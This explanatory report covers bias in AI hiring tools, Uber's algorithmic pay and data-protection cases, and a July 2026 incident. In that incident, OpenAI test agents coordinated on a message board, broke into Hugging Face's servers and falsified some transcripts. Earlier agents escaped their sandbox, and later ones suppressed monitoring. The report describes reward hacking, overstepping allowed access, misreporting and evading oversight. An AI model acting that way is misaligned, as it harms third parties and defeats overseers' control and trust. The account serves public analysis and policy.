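*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the statistical comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. The 85% is how often the researchers detected a bias towards white-associated names. It does not measure the size of that bias or mean that white applicants won 85% of the time, as people often assume.

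In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to others with similar qualifications. With a fixed cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

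In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models picked the woman 57% of the time. They picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 64% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than the applicant's sex.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite on race.

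These results may conflict partly because the models do different things. An embedding model measures how closely two texts match, and its developers may not have trained it to treat people equally. Developers train chatbots further on how to respond to people, which may overcorrect in some settings. Wording also affects the results, as Karvonen and Marks showed. Age has received less attention than race and sex, but *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT rated older men's CVs more highly and assumed that women were younger and less experienced.

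None of these studies tested Workday's products, and developers have since replaced most of the chatbots involved. The studies show that a model can treat otherwise identical applicants differently, but they don't support a general claim that AI screeners favour white men, or that they favour women. An employer has to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and applicants.

The same bias can also pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on how selective the employer is. At the top of An and colleagues' range, the gap is three percentage points. If half of the favoured group gets through, the rates are 50% and 47%, and the ratio of 0.94 passes. If only a tenth gets through, the rates are 10% and 7%, and the ratio of 0.70 fails.

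### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect data, an auditor would have to decide what to measure. Possible standards include selecting applicants from each group at the same rate, making equally reliable recommendations for each group, and making mistakes about each group equally often. These standards generally conflict unless the groups are equally qualified on average.

Chouldechova (2017) showed this with a short formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

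FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

In hiring, p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of applicants the software puts forward who are qualified. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants the software rejects. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants it puts forward.

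The formula follows from counting applicants. If group A has 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified, an FNR of 0.2 means the software rejects 100 of the qualified applicants and puts 400 forward. A PPV of 0.8 means those 400 are 80% of everyone it puts forward, so it puts forward 500 people, 100 of them unqualified. Group A has 500 unqualified applicants in total, so the false positive rate is 20%.

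Now suppose group B has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. With the same PPV and FNR, the software puts forward 240 qualified applicants and 60 unqualified ones. Because 700 applicants in this group are unqualified, the false positive rate is only 8.6%. An unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get through as one from group B. This difference follows from the base rates and the decision to keep PPV and FNR equal, even though nobody has programmed the software to favour group A.

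The table shows the results if the auditor requires a different standard for group B. In every case, the software puts forward the same 240 qualified applicants.

| Group and standard | Put forward, of 1,000 | PPV | FPR | Selection rate relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80% | 20% | 1.00 |
| B, same PPV as A | 300 | 80% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
| B, same FPR as A | 380 | 63% | 20% | 0.76 |
| B, just meeting the four-fifths rule | 400 | 60% | 22.9% | 0.80 |

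Equalizing PPV across the two groups falls far short of the four-fifths rule, and equalizing FPR falls just short. Meeting the rule makes recommendations less reliable for group B, and recruiters who notice may start to discount that group's candidates.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions. A score should mean the same thing in each group, so that 70% of people who score 0.7 are qualified whichever group they belong to. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three conditions can hold only if the same share of each group is qualified or the software predicts perfectly.

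Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica and the maker were both largely right, because they used different measures.

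A further problem in hiring is that nobody knows the true base rates. Employers see how well people perform only if they hire them, so they can't directly count the qualified applicants they rejected. If they use managers' ratings instead, and the managers are biased against a group, that group will look less qualified than it is. An auditor could then find that the software is equally accurate for every group even though it has only reproduced the managers' opinions.

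A regulator that requires employers to test hiring software for bias therefore also has to choose a measure of bias. Testing can't settle that choice, because the measures reflect different views of what employers owe applicants. It can show how much the measures conflict in a particular case, and a better tool can reduce the conflict. New York City chose selection rates, and since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish comparisons of those rates by sex and race, but not by age. It sets no pass mark. Legislators in Colorado and the European Union, who have also written rules that cover automated hiring, face the same choice.

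US federal law also limits the remedies. Since 1991 it has banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. An employer whose tool disadvantages women therefore can't lower the cut-off for women. It has to change the tool for everyone, for instance by dropping a criterion that adds little or having it predict something else.

### Human screeners are biased too

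Defenders of screening software reply that the alternative is a human recruiter, and there is strong evidence that human recruiters discriminate. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent almost 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than the same CVs with typically Black names.

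A later and much larger experiment found a smaller gap. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's largest companies and found that a typically Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) tested for age discrimination with more than 40,000 applications. *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* reports strong evidence of discrimination against older women and weaker evidence of discrimination against older men.

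Software can do better than this, depending on its design. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used recruiting data from a large American company to compare its recruiters with two kinds of algorithm. A conventional algorithm, which learned from past outcomes, picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, but it picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers then built one that gave extra credit to candidates about whom it had little data, so that the company could learn how good they were. This algorithm selected a stronger and more diverse group of candidates than the recruiters did.

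Many employers use software and recruiters together, and Workday's defence relies on the recruiter making the decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent such decisions are by asking 528 people to choose candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, but the result suggests that a human making the final decision is a weak safeguard against a biased ranking.

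Scale is another reason human bias does not excuse the software. Kline and colleagues found that about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, so an applicant could hope for better treatment elsewhere. If many employers buy the same tool, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at each of them, which is essentially what Mobley alleges.

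Software is easier to test for bias than a recruiter because an auditor with access to it can run the same CV through it a thousand times under different names. After more than three years of litigation, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* do not have Workday's bias tests, and Workday has not given them the records of the applicants its tools scored.

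## Worse jobs: pay and dismissal by algorithm on ride-hailing platforms

Algorithmic management affects what a job is like, unlike hiring software, which affects who gets it. About 100,000 people drive for Uber in the UK, and one of their complaints is that the company has taken on too many drivers. Such problems would not appear in a count of jobs lost to AI, or in the notices that some US legislators want employers to file when AI leads to layoffs.

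### How the app manages drivers

Uber's software does most of what a dispatcher and a manager would do at a taxi firm. When the company started in the UK, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. At the 25% rate, a driver who received £15 knew that the passenger had paid £20.

Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by the summer. The software now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. It uses the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see what a trip pays before they accept it, but they don't see the passenger's price, and Uber bars them from asking.

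The software collects trip requests for a few seconds and then matches those passengers with nearby drivers as a group, which Uber calls batched matching, so the closest driver does not always get the trip. Some drivers suspect that they get fewer offers after turning trips down. They can't check this, so the suspicion alone may push them to accept trips they don't want.

Passengers rate drivers from one to five stars, and Uber can remove a driver whose average falls too low. Uber's software also checks for signs of fraud, such as detours that inflate the fare. If Uber deactivates an account, even temporarily, the driver immediately loses all income from the app.

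### The UK pay study

Uber does not publish its records of individual trips, but UK and EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requested this data on behalf of drivers who volunteered. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses the replies, which covered 258 UK drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

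A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are "workers", entitled to the minimum wage, and that they are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays only for driving to a passenger and the trip itself.

Suppose a driver is logged in for 40 hours a week. The table uses the study's average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, for the year before dynamic pricing and the year after. The active hours are the week's pay divided by the hourly rate as Uber defines it.

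| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per active hour, as Uber counts it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Active hours in the week | 24.0 | 21.2 |
| Hours spent waiting | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| Pay for the week | £888 | £762 |

The driver loses £126 a week, or 14%, although pay per active hour falls by only 3%. About £26 of the loss comes from lower pay for active hours and about £99 from extra waiting. The driver still has to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of the remaining £762.

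These averages include people who started driving after the change and earned more than established drivers. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, apparently not adjusted for inflation.

The study does not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall. Binns and colleagues note that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Because most of the loss in the example comes from waiting, an influx of drivers could explain much of it. The volunteers had also signed up with a campaign group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. Only 14% were 50 or older, compared with 32% of all private hire drivers.

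Uber's median share of fares rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean stayed at 25%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be higher on expensive trips, so the mean understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber keeps nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £50 fare, its mean share is 25%, the same as under the old commission, but it has kept £25 out of £60, or 42%.

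The researchers estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. They do not say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation. UK prices rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller.

To test whether pay had become harder to predict, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. Drivers who relied on the previous year's patterns in 2023 could therefore have badly misjudged their pay.

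But a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, which suggests the −54 partly reflects something odd in the 2022 data. Pay in 2024 was again predictable from the previous year's data, with a score of 0.89. The results are therefore better evidence of a disruptive change in 2023 than of lasting unpredictability.

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said its average share over a week had been stable for several years, though it could vary between weeks and drivers, and that drivers could see what each trip paid before accepting it. A stable average is compatible with the mean that Binns and colleagues found, but it doesn't address their findings on waiting time or expensive trips. Uber also calculates its share differently, first subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees. It now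 shows each driver a weekly average share, but figures for every trip would let outsiders check both accounts.

### What data protection law gave drivers

Drivers have also used data protection law to challenge the decisions themselves. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. It allows some exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human review and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

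A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, used these rights against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in the courts of Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In 2021 the lower court largely accepted that people had reviewed Uber's deactivations. But it ordered Ola to explain the automatic penalties it imposed for trips its system classified as invalid, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

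The drivers won much more on appeal in April 2023. Uber told the court that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the decisions as fully automated.

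According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, the appeal court also treated other functions as automated decisions, including allocating trips, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud. The companies had to disclose which factors went into such decisions and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Both companies had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks, but the court held that this did not justify withholding everything.

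The rulings cover only fully automated decisions. For this reason, Metikoš (2023) called them a partial victory in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an article in a Dutch law journal. If a manager makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score, the worker may have no right to an explanation of the score. Metikoš preferred the view of Austria's data protection authority, which had granted a request for information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

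Drivers did not always receive the information they had won a right to. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the cases of two dismissed drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

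In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the original complaint, says the decisions included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent blocks for low ratings.

Uber said it would appeal and denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Toby Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That figure covers one year and excludes the temporary blocks for suspected fraud.

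None of these cases settled whether Uber may let software set drivers' pay without human involvement. That question is now before a court in Amsterdam, in a new claim on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. Worker Info Exchange argues in *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published on Rechtspraak, that automated pay-setting and trip allocation both break Article 22 and that no exception applies.

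The drivers also allege that Uber tailors each driver's pay to the least that driver will accept. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, once told investors that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Uber denies using a driver's behaviour or record of accepting trips to set pay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The company says dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. The GDPR does not set a minimum fare, so even if the drivers win, Uber could owe them compensation and have to change how it makes decisions while still paying low rates.

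### Warehouses and offices

Uber is an extreme case because its drivers rarely deal with a human manager, but ordinary employers also use algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries, conducted for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). About 90% of the US firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

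Most managers said the tools improved their decisions. More than a quarter worried that accountability for mistakes was unclear, and similar shares said they could not easily follow the tools' logic or that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. The survey shows how common these tools are, but its respondents were managers, who are poorly placed to judge whether a monitored worker's job has become worse.

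Evidence on harm is stronger in warehouses, where software can measure how quickly each person works. In 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. An internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, found a link between pace and injuries. Amazon said a second team had reviewed the study and found its conclusions invalid, and accused the committee of using outdated and selective information.

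Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in those with robots, but less severe injuries were about 77% more common. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them walking and heavy lifting, but also let managers expect many more items an hour, which means more repeated movements.

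Other studies find little harm or some benefit. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used German survey data up to 2020 and found no significant harm to the wellbeing or mental health of people in occupations more exposed to AI. Their self-reported physical health improved slightly. But working in an exposed occupation is different from being managed by software, and the data predate today's language models.

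Drivers also value parts of the work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's US data to estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much from its flexible hours as they would have from less flexible arrangements. *Uber Happy?* (Berger, Frey and colleagues, 2019), which had a co-author at Uber, found that London drivers reported higher life satisfaction than other workers in the city, but also more anxiety. Both studies predate dynamic pricing, but they make it hard to argue that algorithmic management is always bad for workers. They are also a reason to look at who sets the targets and whether workers can refuse them.

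### Software that works as intended

Uber's system could pass the checks that would have exposed the sepsis alarm's failures or that might reveal bias in hiring software. It may estimate journey times accurately and offer drivers of every race and sex the same pay. Greater accuracy could even leave drivers worse off if the software became better at predicting the lowest pay they would accept. The EU's AI Act lists worker management as a high-risk use, but a rule requiring systems to be accurate and unbiased does not settle how much a driver should earn.

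Much of the problem is that drivers have little bargaining power. An extra driver waiting for a trip costs Uber almost nothing and shortens passengers' waits, while the driver loses the time and pays for the car. If one driver turns down a trip for £9, another will probably take it. A driver who has bought or leased a car for the work can't easily leave. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay lets platforms continually test what workers will accept in a labour market where they have little power to refuse.

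A traditional taxi firm with too many drivers could also cut pay, but software lets a platform adjust its offer for each trip. Drivers have less to bargain with because they don't know what passengers pay. More transparency would help them bargain, but it would not reduce the number of drivers waiting for work.

Paying drivers for waiting would address the cost more directly. Since 2019, New York City has set minimum pay for ride-hailing trips with a formula that accounts for the time drivers spend without passengers, so the companies bear part of the cost of idle drivers. In 2024 Uber and Lyft responded by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times. The rule supports the pay of drivers who can log in, but drivers lose some of the flexibility they value.

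### The Platform Work Directive and the ILO convention

Labour law can address pay and bargaining power even when nobody has found a fault in the software. Under the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, people are presumed to be employees if a platform controls how they work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment status often determines whether workers get a minimum wage and sick pay and are covered by collective agreements.

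The Directive also regulates the software, and many of these rules protect self-employed people too. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and a human must take any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions. For employees, platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them or endanger their health. The Directive does not set a rate of pay, but on dismissal it goes further than the GDPR, which lets some automated decisions stand if the person can ask for a review.

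Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but in August progress across the EU was slow, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). The main provisions of the Czech draft would apply from 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*. The delay matters to drivers because a directive generally gives them no rights against a private company until their country has passed its own law.

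Countries can also weaken the presumption of employment. The Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that earlier drafts of the Directive listed specific signs that a platform controls its workers, but the final text leaves much of that detail to member states. National courts may still disagree about the same company. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned a lower court's approach and declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees.

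The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted the first binding global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Bot Populi reported that the US and New Zealand governments voted against the treaty, and that governments including those of the UK, India and Japan abstained.

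The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to make platforms give workers clear information about their pay and about automated systems that affect their work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them. They can also request a review if a platform withholds money or closes their account, and the platform must provide "appropriate human involvement". That requirement is less demanding than the EU's rule that a human must decide whether to close an account.

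The convention is weaker on pay. Platform workers in an employment relationship must receive at least the minimum wage, where one applies. For other platform workers, governments only have to consider whether to extend this protection. The convention leaves open whether waiting time counts as work, so a country could comply while the extra waiting found in the UK study stayed unpaid.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the first two ratify, so June 2027 at the earliest. Its rights also cover only platform workers, though Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* argues that automated management can pose the same risks in other jobs. The convention would not give a conventional warehouse employee the right to a review, even if software sets the pace of work and recommends dismissal.

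## Frontier risk in practice: the break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, tests led OpenAI's agents to break into the servers of Hugging Face, whose website hosts more than a million AI models. Unlike Uber's drivers, who had signed up for the app that managed them, Hugging Face had no part in the tests.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. The agents ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the prototype.

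### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

On 8 July, OpenAI started tests with tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. It had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat, noticed that others were running alongside them, and began exchanging messages on an improvised board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

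Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer without solving the task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published a month before the investigation, had explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

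Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI describes it as a common problem in training and testing, but it usually stays inside the test.

Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to the investigators, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group. A passage that a reader quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes at least one agent that refused after concluding that the activity was malicious. The evidence for these motives is the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, which is useful but may not fully explain why a model acts as it does.

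Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten of all OpenAI agents would attack a stranger. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, although most of the others never found the board and so never faced the choice.

### The damage, and how it came to light

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the server units that process datasets on Hugging Face's live site. They took full control of at least one machine, reached passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* says they also used four accounts at four other online services, and puts the number of hostile actions at roughly 17,600.

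OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to replace the affected credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The attack on Hugging Face began to slow on 12 July. By then many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had finished their runs, and the attack had produced little that helped them with the scoring. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it, days before OpenAI made the connection. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July.

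OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and told Hugging Face. But California's attorney general says OpenAI has claimed that it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. In either account, OpenAI took about six days after the attack ended to realise that its agents had carried it out.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In May, agents that could not reach files they needed for training tasks began leaving each other notes on an internal server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in another cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

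On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the break-in began the next day. Incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

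These early events may also help explain the later behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, so training may have rewarded the model for doing both. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine, after serious incidents, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

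The August investigation could not settle this. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused on 7 to 13 July, leaving out the earlier incidents and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. They took no payment and received more than a thousand full transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One reader on LessWrong objected to these terms and suggested requiring companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US transport safety board gets after a crash.

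The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked. The changes were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. But incident investigators also depend on these transcripts.

### How it differed from a faulty product

Epic's sepsis alarm was built for one task, while OpenAI's models had a general ability to find weaknesses, make plans and work together. Nobody had built them specifically to break into Hugging Face, and a company could use the same ability to find and repair holes in its own network. A list of approved uses would not have revealed what the agents were going to do.

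The victim, Hugging Face, was also an outsider, with no contract covering these tests and no chance to refuse the risk. It could only defend its servers as it would against any other attacker. By contrast, a hospital can negotiate with Epic or turn off Epic's alarm, and a rejected applicant can at least try to sue the employer or its supplier.

OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only inside the test. No hospital, employer or platform was using them. The prototype was not on sale, and although GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, the agents using it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. According to OpenAI, those safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe.

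Testing the sepsis alarm on past records before using it would have put no patient at risk, but the safety test of OpenAI's models was itself dangerous. A rule that applies only once a company releases a product would have come too late, which is one reason some people want rules on the model itself.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

AI models became much better at hacking during 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them on simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both did so in every completed run, without human help.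 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in, never took over that network.

The results suggest that a repeat of the July incident with a newer model could be much more serious. They don't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-guarded company, because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

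One way for a model to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity by OpenAI is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

Evidence on biological weapons is harder to collect than evidence on cyberattacks, because researchers can simulate an entire cyberattack but can't safely let a novice build a biological weapon with a model's advice. They have to test separate steps, such as troubleshooting lab work, and then judge how difficult the remaining steps would be. A model that answers difficult biology questions well may still be of little use to someone who lacks materials and practical skill.

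Developers nevertheless take the risk seriously. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In the same 2026 statement on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it had published its risk framework well before models approached their current level in biology and chemistry. That is OpenAI's own judgement and doesn't measure how much a model would help an attacker, so the evidence is weaker than it is for hacking.

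The clearest warning about loss of human control came after the break-in. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article on California's lawsuit. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In July, OpenAI had failed to recognise what its monitoring tools were showing, but more attentive staff will not be enough if agents can turn those tools off.

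### A warning shot or an ordinary security failure?

One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last one we get. But law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the real problem was self-serving hype, which pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes.

The sceptics have a good case. OpenAI had told its models to hack, removed their safeguards and put them in a sandbox with serious flaws. Calling what followed unprecedented also advertises how powerful the company's models are and draws attention away from its own security. California's attorney general makes a similar complaint about talk of "rogue" AI, even though he considers the incident very dangerous.

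But Klonick wrote on 29 July, four weeks before the investigators described how hundreds of agents had organised themselves. An ordinary security failure lets an attacker in or leaves data exposed. Here, the software OpenAI was testing became the attacker, chose a target nobody had given it, and kept going for days without OpenAI noticing. Poor security made this possible, but it doesn't explain why so many agents joined in after recognising that the attack was wrong.

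The incident was still far from a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they lost interest in Hugging Face partly because it did not help them pass. The investigators did not report that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or gain lasting power. We can infer little from the attack about whether similar agents could disable a hospital or a power grid, where they would face different defences and might have less reason to attack.

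The break-in weakens the reassuring argument that an AI system would need hostile goals to do serious damage. These agents attacked a third party to get a better score. We don't know how likely the same motive is to cause a catastrophe. We can't estimate that probability from one incident, or even from a count of incidents, unless we also know how many tests companies run and how many failures they miss.

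### California's lawsuit

Soon after the attack, Pennsylvania joined 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the company never offered it to the public.

California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group, in a state court in San Francisco.

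Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, tested them without adequate supervision, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The published part of the dispute does not show how serious most of those cases were.

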